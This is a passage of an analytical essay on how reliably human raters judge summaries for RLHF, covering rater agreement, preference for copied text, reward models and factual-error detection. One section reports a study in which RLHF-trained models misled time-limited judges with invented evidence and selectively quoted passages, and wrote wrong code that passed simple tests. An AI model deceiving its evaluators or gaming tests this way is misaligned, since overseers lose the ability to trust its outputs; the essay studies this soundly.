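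The paper is also inconsistent about what 38% and 46% measure. In the main text they are the rates at which researchers agreed with raters, but in the appendix table they are the rates at which raters agreed with one another. If the main text is right, the evidence for a shared rule disappears. The error bars suggest the table is right. Raters had judged many more comparisons in common than the researchers had, so the rate for two raters should have the smallest error, and in the table it does.

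### The same task with closer supervision

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement again in 2020, after training and supervising their raters much more closely. Each comparison now had two summaries, so chance agreement was 50%, and the raw percentages aren't comparable with those from 2019. The bracketed figures below put them on a common scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Who is compared | 2019, four summaries | 2020, two summaries |
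|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% (0.48) | 73% ± 4 (0.46) |
| Two raters | 46% (0.28) | 72% (0.44) |
| A researcher and a rater | 38% (0.17) | 77% ± 2 (0.54) |

Researchers agreed with one another no better in 2020 than in 2019, so some of the difficulty seems to come from the task itself. But raters reached the researchers' level of agreement in that time, which means the 2019 gap between the two groups was not inherent to judging summaries.

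The comparison is rough. The 2020 rates leave out cases where either person was indifferent, which raises them. The figure for agreement between two raters covers the whole training set, while the other two 2020 figures cover only summaries from one supervised model. Over the whole training set, raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time. Agreement also varied with the difficulty of the comparison and the rater's proficiency, from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

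Much of the remaining disagreement looks like ordinary error. If everyone aims at the same answer and errs independently, two people who agree 72% of the time must each be right about 83% of the time. A majority vote of three raters should then agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues tried this on the comparisons with enough labels, voting raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. That is close to the figure expected if raters and researchers had a common target, though we can't tell from this how much nuance the target included.

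### What discussion can settle

The researchers agreed about 95% of the time in cases they had discussed with one another, compared with 65% to 80% otherwise. The 95% figure is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that people cannot agree.

This evidence is limited because Stiennon and colleagues do not report how many cases the researchers discussed or how they chose them. Discussion may have revealed a sentence that someone had overlooked, in which case the disagreement was a mistake. Or one researcher may have persuaded another to treat a missing point as worse than a small invention. They would then agree because they had adopted a convention, and a different team might have adopted another.

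*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement as noise if correcting mistakes or clarifying the task would remove it, and as signal if people have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences to answer. Disagreement about how to weigh accuracy against emphasis doesn't fit neatly into either category. Clearer instructions could remove it, but someone would first have to choose a weighting that the text being summarised doesn't determine.

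Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, initially chose exactly the same answer for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed their differences. After they had corrected errors and set aside cases where they accepted each other's answers as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective, usually because annotators had interpreted a comment differently. If rating summaries is similar, a review would resolve a good part of the disagreement between raters, but not all of it.

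The 95% figure rules out the strongest version of the claim, that careful people have no common ground on nuance. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, that raters who work alone and can't discuss cases may disagree often enough to make the signal noisy. Most of the 2020 comparisons had only one rater, so no one would have noticed a disagreement.

### Four votes to three

Stiennon and colleagues include one comparison that divided their raters. The post being summarised is from a Reddit forum on wedding planning. The writer's mother left when she was 14, and on Friday she is going to look at wedding dresses with her future mother-in-law. She worries that trying them on will make her cry about not having a mother there, and that this will offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming to help. She is also having trouble with her bridal party because her best friend lives out of state and a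 sister she isn't close to expects to be maid of honour.

According to Summary A, the writer is unsure whether to try on dresses and whether the bridal party can get things done. In Summary B, she expects to "turn into a blubbering baby and offend my mother-in-law". The researchers considered A inaccurate because the writer never says she is unsure whether to try on dresses. They considered B entirely accurate but thought it missed the essence of the post. Four raters chose A and three chose B.

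A rater looking for familiar wording would have chosen B, which takes "blubbering baby" straight from the post, but most of these raters didn't. The written instructions may have helped A because they gave more weight to essence than to accuracy, though they also stated that there were no fixed rules for trading one against the other.

Choosing between the summaries is messier than the choice between accuracy and essence that the researchers' description suggests. A covers more of the post but makes an anxious woman sound merely undecided. B includes the fear of crying that runs through the post, but misstates the writer's certainty by turning a worry into a prediction. Neither mentions the absent mother, who is the reason for the fear. Two raters could both put essence first and still choose differently, one because A covers both problems and the other because B conveys the feeling.

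Disagreement like this could cancel nuance out of the ratings, because the raters may differ about what the message is. But the researchers picked this case from ten comparisons that divided the raters, to illustrate a conflict between accuracy and coverage. One case can't show how often such conflicts occur.

### What a reward model does with a split vote

A reward model that exactly fitted all seven votes on the wedding post would score A above B by log(4/3), or 0.29. If only one rater labels each comparison, the training data records a clear win for whichever summary that rater chose. Developers who collect several labels often keep only the majority's choice, which turns a four-to-three split into a clear win for A.

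Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied how reward models handle such cases. They used two collections of chatbot responses in which several people had judged each pair. Raters disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other, not counting ties and slight preferences. Reward models trained on these labels favoured one response about as strongly when raters were divided as when raters agreed, even if the training data included every individual label.

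Disagreements about nuance may not cancel out in the reward model. If raters split over the message of a summary, the model can still score one summary much higher than another for something else it has learned to reward, such as length or closeness to the source, so surface features may decide the comparison.

Zhang and colleagues also examined why raters disagreed. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Each case could have several causes. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled cases in one collection and 44% in the other, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes.

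That conclusion depends on how they interpreted other people's choices. When three of them sorted the same 50 examples from each collection, their agreement on the full set of causes was 0.59 for one collection and 0.58 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rater who picked the shorter response because it was quicker to read would look like one who prefers brevity.

### Whether there is a preference to record

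Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a label often does not record a view the rater holds, although the discussion so far assumes that it does. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion only when asked. They illustrate their four-category taxonomy with cases where one person rated the same chatbot response more than once on a scale up to 100.

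| Category | What lies behind the rating | Example and ratings | Cases, of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference, only a need to give an answer | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion about the task, or careless reading | A reply that only repeats the question: 47, 1 | 4 |
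| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement with a political statement: 63, 85 | 1 |

Constructed preferences are the most relevant to nuance. A rater comparing two summaries of the wedding post might notice the invented doubts in A on Monday and choose B, then notice on Thursday that B leaves out the bridal party and choose A. Both choices would be honest, but the rater would have no settled view of how the two faults compare.

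The 44 cases come from a larger check of how consistent people were. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in which one person had rated two nearly identical items. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them, or 20%. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful various requests were, the figure was 240 of 673, or 36%. Some of the PluriHarms gaps were reasonable, because four of the seven pairs of requests differed in how harmful they were. Where the requests meant the same thing, 16.7% of the ratings were more than 30 points apart.

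The inconsistency also did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The researchers found no personal characteristics that predicted inconsistency, and they report that it persisted among people who passed attention checks, which counts against blaming it all on carelessness.

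The taxonomy is easier to apply to a greeting than to a summary. The researchers sorted the 44 cases by judging for themselves whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content. They had selected these cases because the ratings disagreed, so the 25 non-attitudes do not show that 57% of all ratings are empty. They accept that nobody knows how common the problem is in other datasets. Some of the gaps may come from the 100-point scale, since a person who wavers between 54 and 87 might still choose the same response every time in a direct comparison.

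Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters understand the task. One rater may take a "good summary" to mean one with no errors, and another may take it to mean one that would satisfy the original writer. Each could give the same answer every time, so both would pass, and only asking them what they meant would reveal the difference.

Asking raters to repeat the same comparisons weeks later would help separate two explanations for their disagreement. Raters who repeat their own choices but differ from one another have different standards, while raters who reverse their own choices have no settled standard to average. The agreement rates published in 2019 and 2020 compare different people, so they cannot be used to distinguish these explanations.

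### When the rater's state changes the answer

A rater's judgement might also change with fatigue, stress or mood. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calls a sustained, systematic change of this kind a *rater state shift*. Averaging across raters would not remove it if poor working conditions pushed most of them in the same direction.

Let $f$ be the fraction of labels that raters give in the altered state, and $\delta$ the resulting change in the probability of choosing one output over another. The average probability of that choice then changes by $f\delta$. If a fifth of labels are affected and the change is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. That adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward, and the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the favoured output by 3.3 if $\beta$ is 0.1.

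Hiring more people from the same workplace wouldn't correct this, because $f\delta$ doesn't depend on the number of raters. Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1. These raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

These values are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a shift among people who compare model outputs. Their case rests mainly on reports of psychological strain among content moderators. They predict that distressed raters will favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. This could plausibly extend to summaries, since about two thirds of the Reddit posts in the 2020 study concerned relationships, and a worn-out rater may respond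 differently to the emotion in them. But a tired rater might equally well stop weighing tone and just check facts, in which case the state shift would cause effort-saving rather than be an alternative explanation.

Stiennon and colleagues checked for slow changes in their raters' standards. In most batches they included comparisons between reference summaries and summaries from their supervised model. The rate at which raters preferred one to the other stayed roughly constant, so a large drift during the project is unlikely. This check wouldn't detect a change between the first and last hour of a shift, or a bias that the raters had from the first day.

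## The view that raters followed their instructions and often chose well

A rater in 2019 could have read every word and still picked the copied summary most of the time. The written instructions gave raters a reason to reject a paraphrase but not a copy, and the human-written summaries that lost to copies were often poor.

### What the instructions asked for

Ziegler and colleagues gave raters very short instructions, which the paper prints in full. Raters were to read the text and select the best summary, using three signs of a good summary and one of a bad one. The version for news articles added a second sign of a bad summary. The table shows whether a summary made entirely of sentences copied from the source could fall short on each sign.

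| Criterion | Used for | Can a copy fall short? |
|---|---|---|
| Good: useful, and a good summary in general | Reddit and news | Yes |
| Good: accurately states the important points | Reddit and news | Yes, by copying the wrong sentences |
| Good: makes sense on its own | Reddit and news | Yes, if a sentence depends on an earlier one |
| Bad: includes information that is not in the text | Reddit and news | No |
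| Bad: includes quotations that are not verbatim | News only | No |

The instructions list only faults that text copied from the source cannot have. A summary is bad if it adds a fact but not if it omits one, except that a summary with a large gap may fail to state the important points. The instructions don't mention emphasis, tone or degree of certainty.

In the Mill Lane library example, a careful rater who took the instructions literally could reject the rewritten summary for including information that isn't in the text, because the report never states outright that the library "now looks likely to stay open". The copied summary breaks neither prohibition, even though it leaves out all the good news.

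Still, the instructions didn't require that choice. A rater who gave equal thought to the first three criteria would have noticed that the copy omits the most important point.

### How OpenAI described them afterwards

In its 2019 blog post, OpenAI wrote of the raters that it had "only asked them to ensure accuracy", which leaves out most of the printed list of instructions. In the paper, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but the printed instructions don't mention redundancy. According to both accounts, nobody told raters to penalise copying, and the printed instructions don't tell them to.

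How much blame the raters deserve depends on what OpenAI asked them to do. It asked for summaries that were useful and stated the important points, as well as being accurate, so a rater who chose a copy that missed the point over a decent paraphrase was not following the instructions. If OpenAI had asked only for accuracy, the copy would have been the right choice, however badly it missed the point.

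Raters may have learned how to weigh redundancy from the hundred or so examples that the researchers had judged for them. For the simpler tasks of continuing a story in a given style, raters had about fifty such examples, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that the written instructions therefore "do not completely define the task". The same must be true of the instructions for summaries. The paper doesn't reproduce the examples, so it is unclear whether they taught raters to favour copied text, avoid it, or neither.

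### A second look at the news references

Whether raters were wrong to choose copies also depends on the summaries they rejected. In 2019, raters preferred lead-3 to the reference summary on 89% of news articles. The more closely supervised raters of 2020 also preferred lead-3, so Stiennon and colleagues reviewed the judgements to find out why.

These raters scored each summary from 1 to 7. Lead-3 averaged 6.23 and the references 5.54. In 20 of 143 cases lead-3 scored at least three points higher, while the references won by a similar margin in only seven. The researchers read the raters' explanations for the 20 cases and found they made sense. Thirteen of the references omitted a key point of the article, and ten added information that wasn't in it, so at least three did both.

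The references are "highlights" from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline, but the dataset doesn't include headlines. One randomly drawn article in the 2019 paper reports that Google is launching a wireless service called Project Fi. The reference gives the price, the partner networks and the compatible phone without mentioning Google. The trained policy copied two sentences, which explain that Google wants to be the reader's mobile network and how the service keeps bills low. A rater told to choose a summary that makes sense on its own had good reason to choose the copied sentences.

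Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the raters' judgements were reasonable, and that using the highlights as reference summaries might be a problem. OpenAI likewise conceded in *learning to summarize with human feedback*, its blog post about the 2020 work, that the references for both news and Reddit "are not the highest possible quality". A year earlier the company had called them accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

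Part of lead-3's advantage was length, since it was about 50% longer than the references and longer summaries covered more. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that each extra 100 characters added 0.34 points to lead-3's score. Shortening it from 475 characters to the references' 314 would therefore cost it 0.55 points:

$$6.23 - 0.34 \times \frac{475 - 314}{100} \approx 5.68$$

Adjusting lead-3 to the references' length leaves it only 0.14 points ahead of them, but the gap depends on which summary's length is adjusted. An extra 100 characters added only 0.14 points to the references' score, so lengthening them to match lead-3 would raise them to about 5.77 and leave lead-3 ahead by 0.46. On either calculation, a three-sentence copy does at least as well as the human-written summary.

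The researchers checked only the 20 cases that lead-3 won by the most, where a fault in the reference would be easiest to find. These cases also account for most of the difference in scores. Removing them would cut the gap from 0.69 to about 0.2, though this estimate slightly favors the references because it keeps the seven cases they won easily. The 2020 raters therefore saw no large difference between the two on most articles. The 2019 raters had to pick a winner, and a forced choice can turn many slight preferences into a lopsided result. Still, the 2020 scores support the direction of the 2019 choices better than they support the 89 to 11 margin.

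The 2020 scores are also a poor test of whether raters notice nuance in news, because their instructions were to put less emphasis on whether a news summary matched the article's intent.

### What other judges made of the same references

Experts outside OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. For *SummEval* (2020), three people who had written academic work on summarisation scored summaries of 100 articles from the same news collection on four dimensions, each from 1 to 5. They rated lead-3 above the references on all four.

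| Dimension | Lead-3 | References |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence (the sentences build on one another) | 4.16 | 3.26 |
| Consistency (the source supports every statement) | 4.98 | 4.47 |
| Fluency (each sentence is well written) | 4.94 | 4.79 |
| Relevance (only important content) | 4.14 | 3.77 |

The relevance score is the strongest evidence, because a lazy preference for familiar wording wouldn't explain it. The experts rescored summaries when they disagreed sharply, and they had instructions to mark down excess information. They agreed with the 2019 raters about lead-3, but ordinary raters don't necessarily judge as experts do. Crowd workers scored the same summaries for *SummEval*, and their scores were almost uncorrelated with the experts'.

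Two other studies offer similar evidence. In *Learning by Semantic Similarity Makes Abstractive Summarization Better* (2020), people rated summaries by the model BART as more readable and more relevant than the references. The researchers attributed this partly to poor references. *References Matter* (2025) compared the references with ten summaries of each article that crowd workers had written to clear guidelines, instead of asking people which summaries they preferred. On measures of shared wording, the original references scored worse than the output of every summarisation model in all but one case. However, these measures favour summaries that keep the article's words, and the references did better on measures designed to capture meaning.

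An earlier experiment, in *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning* (2018), found the opposite. Five people ranked four summaries of each of 20 news articles by how informative and fluent they were. They put the human-written highlights first 39% of the time and the article's opening sentences first only 11% of the time. REFRESH, a model that also copied whole sentences but chose them from anywhere in the article, came first 35% of the time, and its results did not differ significantly from the highlights'. The participants evidently cared which sentences a summary copied but didn't mind the copying itself.

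The experimenters also wrote questions based on the highlights and had other people answer them from a summary alone. Readers of the opening sentences got 36% right, while readers of REFRESH's selections got 66%. The test assumes that the highlights contain the right information, which is the point in dispute, and it used only 20 articles. Still, the result is a reason not to treat lead-3's superiority as settled, even for news.

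Raters favored human writers in a more recent study, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026). They scored human references and summaries from five current models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which was which. The references scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, on a five-point scale. The human advantage grew on every dataset when newly written human summaries replaced the references. We would expect this if the 2019 references lost partly because they were bad summaries, although these raters scored each quality separately and may have paid more attention.

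### Why Reddit is harder to explain

The defence of the raters is weaker for Reddit. The 2019 raters preferred lead-3 to the references on 97% of Reddit posts, a larger margin than on news, although the start of a Reddit post is usually a much worse summary than the start of a news article.

*Facet-Aware Evaluation for Extractive Summarization* (2019) describes a quirk of the news collection that helps lead-3. In many articles the fourth sentence is "scroll down for video", and the three sentences before it are often enough to summarise the article. Sentences similar to these three often appear later, so the first three may not belong to the main body. For these articles, lead-3 may be copying a summary that a journalist wrote.

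Reddit posts have no such feature. In the first three sentences of the wedding post, the writer is unsure whether she wants advice or a rant, gives the date of her engagement, and mentions that planning has been a struggle from the start. The dresses, her mother and her future mother-in-law come later. The larger of the two final reward models that Stiennon and colleagues trained in 2020 scored the reference summary above the first three sentences of a post 56% of the time, and above three random sentences 60% of the time. By that measure, the opening of a post is only slightly better as a summary than three random sentences from it.

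It is therefore no surprise that simple copying baselines did poorly on Reddit in 2020. The puzzle is why they had done so well the year before. Besides writing new instructions and limiting the length of the references, Stiennon and colleagues had changed the following:

- **The raters.** They recruited through three companies, trained everyone on a shared set of comparisons, and explained their own choices on some of them.
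- **The posts.** They kept only posts from forums that the general public could follow, and removed comments and references with too much profanity. They also included each post's title.
- **The test.** Raters scored the copying baselines from 1 to 7, whereas the 2019 raters had chosen directly between lead-3 and the reference.

Better references must explain some of the reversal. The 2020 filters would probably have removed both the joke about Emma and the post about voting machines, which seems to be a reply to someone else's comment.

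A figure in the 2020 paper helps to show how much the filtering of references could explain. The reward model scored the discarded references more than 0.5 points lower on average than the ones the researchers kept, which lowers the odds of a rater preferring them by a factor of about 1.6. In 2019 the majority of three raters chose lead-3 on 97% of posts. If raters chose independently and all posts were alike, each rater must have chosen lead-3 about 90% of the time, or at odds of nine to one. Making those odds even would take a change of $\log 9$, or about 2.2 points. Even if every reference in 2019 had been of the discarded kind, replacing them would account for less than a quarter of that change.

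This estimate is rough, because it applies the 2020 raters' scale to the 2019 raters' choices. It also covers only the final round of filtering, which cut the collection from about 288,000 posts to 123,000. Earlier rounds had already cut it from about three million, and nobody measured how much those rounds improved the references. Even so, the filter on the references is probably not the main cause.

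Another 2019 result counts against the raters. They preferred lead-3 to the supervised model on 97% of Reddit posts, as often as they preferred it to the human-written references. Only eight of 30 summaries from the supervised model were accurate. If raters were following the instruction to reject invented information, the references should have done better against lead-3 than a model that usually got something wrong. Other faults in the references could have cancelled out this advantage, but raters who simply picked the copied text would also have produced the same result in both comparisons.

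The raters' choices can therefore be defended well on news articles but only partly on Reddit posts. It is impossible to tell from the comparison with 2020 how much of the improvement came from the raters themselves, their training or their instructions.

### The case for putting accuracy first

Someone who reads a summary instead of the source usually can't tell when it is false. A copied summary may be dull or incomplete, but its sentences come from the source. Ziegler and colleagues saw this as the main advantage of their copying model, since the alternatives wrote "natural, plausible-looking summaries that are often lies". They also cite earlier work that found inconsistencies in 30% of the summaries from the supervised models it tested.

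A small calculation shows how strong this argument was in 2019. Suppose an accurate paraphrase is worth $g$ more than a copy because it conveys the message better, while a false paraphrase is worth $L$ less than a copy. If a paraphrase is false with probability $q$, it is the better bet only when

$$(1-q)\,g > qL, \qquad \text{or} \qquad L < \frac{1-q}{q}\,g$$

The most accurate paraphrasing model in 2019 got only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries right. Choosing the paraphrase over a copy therefore made sense only if a falsehood did less than 0.58 times as much harm as nuance did good, and few people would accept that ratio. On news, 20 of 30 summaries were accurate, which raises the threshold to 2. If a model were accurate 95% of the time, the threshold would be 19, and preferring copies on principle would be much harder to defend.

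The calculation applies to someone who has to choose without checking, such as a developer deciding which kind of model to release. A rater can check a particular paraphrase against the source on the screen. Raters have good reason to check carefully because paraphrases are generally unreliable, but that doesn't justify rejecting an accurate one. It is even less of a reason to reject a reference written by a person, unless that reference is also inaccurate.

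A copy can also mislead, as the one about voting machines would have done. Putting accuracy first favours copying only if accuracy means that each sentence matches the source. If accuracy means that the reader ends up with true beliefs about the source, some copies are inaccurate.

The 2020 data can be used to test whether a preference for copied wording is a sign of carelessness. Stiennon and colleagues measured how much of each summary's wording came from the post, and how often people preferred the summary with more copied wording. Random choice would favor that summary 50% of the time.

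| Who judged | Which model wrote both summaries | More copied summary preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Smaller supervised model | 62.3% ± 4.1 |
| Raters | Smaller supervised model | 58.0% ± 1.2 |
| Raters | Larger supervised model | 56.4% ± 0.6 |
| Raters | Larger model trained on raters' choices | 52.7% ± 2.1 |

The researchers favoured copied wording at least as much as the raters did. They had good reason to judge carefully, so a moderate preference for copying isn't by itself evidence that raters took a shortcut. The hundred examples used to teach the 2019 raters their task may also have favoured copying. If the researchers picked accurate summaries from a model that was usually accurate only when it copied, they would have repeatedly shown raters copied summaries as the best choice, without meaning to.

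The preference also shrank as the models improved, as we would expect if raters had been choosing copies for their accuracy. But comparisons between two summaries from the best model were generally harder, and raters agreed less often, so some of the decline may be noise moving the figure towards 50%.

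## Whether facts are easier for raters to check than tone

In tests, raters miss many factual errors, especially in confident text. Yet all three explanations assume that raters usually notice when a summary gets a fact wrong. A rater who is saving effort checks facts because that is quick, an honest rater agrees with other raters about facts, and a rater who follows OpenAI's instructions rejects summaries with invented details.

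In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) assume that raters who want to save effort will judge fluency and style, because facts take more work to check. OpenAI instead thought its raters saved effort by looking for copied text. Both could be right, because finding a copied sentence is much quicker than deciding whether a paraphrase is true.

### Errors that raters miss

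Hosking and colleagues asked language models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They included a hidden instruction to sound cautious in some answers and authoritative in others. Crowd workers then marked errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked a sample. The table shows how often each group found an error, excluding answers in which the model refused the task. A mismatch is a statement that misrepresents the prompt, which for a summary means the article.

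| Style of answer | Mismatches: workers / researchers | Factual errors: workers / researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% / 14.6% | 7.1% / 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 5.0% / 15.2% | 4.3% / 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% / 19.3% | 2.2% / 24.6% |

Workers found mismatches at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at about a seventh of the researchers' rate in assertive ones. They found factual errors in assertive answers at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate.

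The researchers judged only about 60 answers in each style, so the differences between styles in their figures could be due to chance. They also knew what they were testing. And they combined the workers' judgments by majority, so an error that only one worker in four noticed didn't count. None of this explains why the workers' figures fall as the answers become more assertive while the researchers' figures rise. The models are long out of date, but the gap between the workers' and the researchers' figures is a finding about people.

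In a separate experiment, one group of workers marked errors in answers and another scored the same answers for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and mismatches lowered it much less. The researchers also included answers to different prompts. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often than normal answers, though they were no less accurate. A bad overall impression seems to have affected how workers judged the facts.

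A good impression can hide errors. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the source. One false sentence should make a summary unfaithful. If a summary has two true sentences and one false one, a strict rater gives it 0, but a rater who averages the sentence scores gets 0.67 and may let it pass.

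Zhang, Feng and Zhou had five language models judge each sentence, then compared the results with the human labels. On two of the collections, the labels followed the average sentence more closely than the worst one, whichever model did the judging. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models. Model errors can distort this comparison, because a single mistaken flag changes the worst-sentence score completely but barely changes the average. A model that is wrong about 12% of sentences would wrongly flag at least one in roughly two thirds of faithful eight-sentence summaries. The researchers therefore worked out how accurate the models had to be for the comparison to hold, and checked the models' accuracy against 492 sentences labelled by hand.

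Their most convincing evidence comes from summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models flagged the same sentence or sentences as false. An annotator reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and found that 61 were unsupported. The share of summaries labelled faithful that had such a flag ranged from 2% in one collection to 40% in another. Some of the errors were stray website text, which a rater may have noticed but not thought worth marking down.

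People who reviewed disputed labels for *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) also mostly sided with language models against the original human annotators. However, the models had given detailed reasons for their verdicts, and a good argument can persuade people of a wrong answer. The reviewers disagreed among themselves, partly because they had different ideas of what counts as a hallucination (a statement the source doesn't support).

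Experienced, decently paid raters can still disagree about factual errors. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, hired professional proofreaders at roughly $25 to $30 an hour. Each read 100 news articles with three summaries apiece, which works out at six to eight minutes per article. Three of them judged the same CNN and Daily Mail articles. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three pairs scored 0.52, 0.25 and 0.13 on factual errors. The researchers had expected much higher agreement. They suggest that some proofreaders may have tolerated vague wording more than others, or that the checking was hard.

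### Three minutes and a long story

The task is even harder when the source is long. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 35 people judge a model's answers to questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, and the model argued for one of them. The judges could see the passage but had only three minutes. Reading it all would take about twenty minutes at the speed de Langis and colleagues measured for chatbot responses.

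The judges had every reason to try, since a correct verdict paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50, and they used the full three minutes. They were still wrong 41% to 43% of the time, when tossing a coin would have made them wrong 50% of the time. After the model had been through RLHF, they did worse:

| Reward model used in training | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
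|---|---|---|
| Trained on judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. A judge who looked up such a quotation would find it in the passage and still be misled, as a reader of the copied voting-machine summary would be.

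Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming. Judges had ten minutes and could run each program on their own tests. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. The researchers trained a model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, and its wrong programs often also passed the judges' tests. The share of wrong programs that judges accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though the judges spent slightly longer on each program.

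The training half of this study has serious problems. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll on the conference blog ICLR Blogposts, reports that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable for the model, and that the reward model never saw the passage. After they fixed these faults and used a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

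That undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and the original judges accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers, however the model came to write them. The original results still show that motivated people can judge poorly when they don't have time to read all the evidence. Those judges were assessing arguments, though, and raters of summaries may have an easier job.

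### How raters treat doubt

Researchers can measure one part of nuance, degree of certainty, at least crudely by counting words. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four collections of preference labels, including OpenAI's summary comparisons, for phrases that express doubt or confidence. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. If the two groups are the same size, raters chose about 47% of the texts that contained such a phrase.

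Raters had a small bias against doubt. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged text about 9% less often than plain text. They didn't favour emphatic confidence either. Phrases like "I'm certain" were slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones (2.95% against 2.72%).

Training can amplify a small bias. If a reward model learned the 47% figure exactly, the optimal policy with $\beta$ at 0.1 would cut the odds of hedged wording to about a third of their original value. Reward models may also have stronger biases than raters do. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), all the reward models tested scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy in recognising correct answers also fell by an average of 22.6% when those answers expressed uncertainty. But a reward model's biases are poor evidence of what people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found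 that reward models favoured vague and jargon-heavy answers more than people did.

People may have good reason to distrust a hedge. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) added expressions of doubt to only the statements that an AI model had got wrong. People's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct statements hardly changed. When the model chose where to hedge, it sometimes hedged correct statements, and acceptance of these fell from 87% to 49%. The study was small, and the differences in this second condition were not statistically significant. Still, the results fit the idea that people take doubt as a warning that a statement may be wrong.

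A rater who treats "may" as a sign of weakness would penalize some summaries for being faithful. In a chatbot's own claims, the word usually expresses the chatbot's doubt, but in a summary stating that the council "may close" the library, it expresses the council's.

Leaving the word out can also do harm. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, participants saw the start of an AI model's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatically confident ones.

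Zhou and colleagues did not report the summary comparisons separately or check whether the doubt in a text matched its source. Texts that express doubt may also be worse in other ways. Their figures show a slight bias against doubt across all the labels, and we can only guess whether raters penalize a summary for repeating its source's doubts.

### The hotel study

Raters also make factual mistakes for reasons other than being too trusting. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) examined short promotional highlights that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. The study began with 120 highlights, each checked by 30 people for hallucinations and contradictions. Excluding everyone who had missed one very obvious hallucination left 19 to 22 judgements per highlight. The remaining raters still often disagreed about whether a hallucination was present.

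The genre may explain some of this. The researchers did not count promotional phrases such as "a local gem" as errors, even when nothing in the description supported them. Another rater could reasonably have counted some of them.

In a second study, 124 other workers were asked to mark the exact words that were wrong in a set of 496 highlights. Each worker also got two highlights with planted errors, such as views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% passed these checks, although passing raised their pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour.

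Specialists at the company then reviewed a sample of the words the workers had marked as errors and found no error in slightly over half of them. That share was higher for longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked information as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the description. The instructions had encouraged them to use the browser's search function.

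This could help explain the 2019 results. If raters treat anything they can't find in the source as invented, they will accept a copied sentence, which they can find by searching, but may reject a true paraphrase whose words don't appear there.

In the first hotel study, the number of words a highlight shared with its description had a correlation of 0.63 with raters' judgements of whether it was free of errors. A language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another did only slightly better, at 0.67. Raters may have been using familiar wording as a sign of accuracy. But highlights that share fewer words with the description may also contain more errors, and a correlation can't separate the two explanations.

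### Judging tone when asked to

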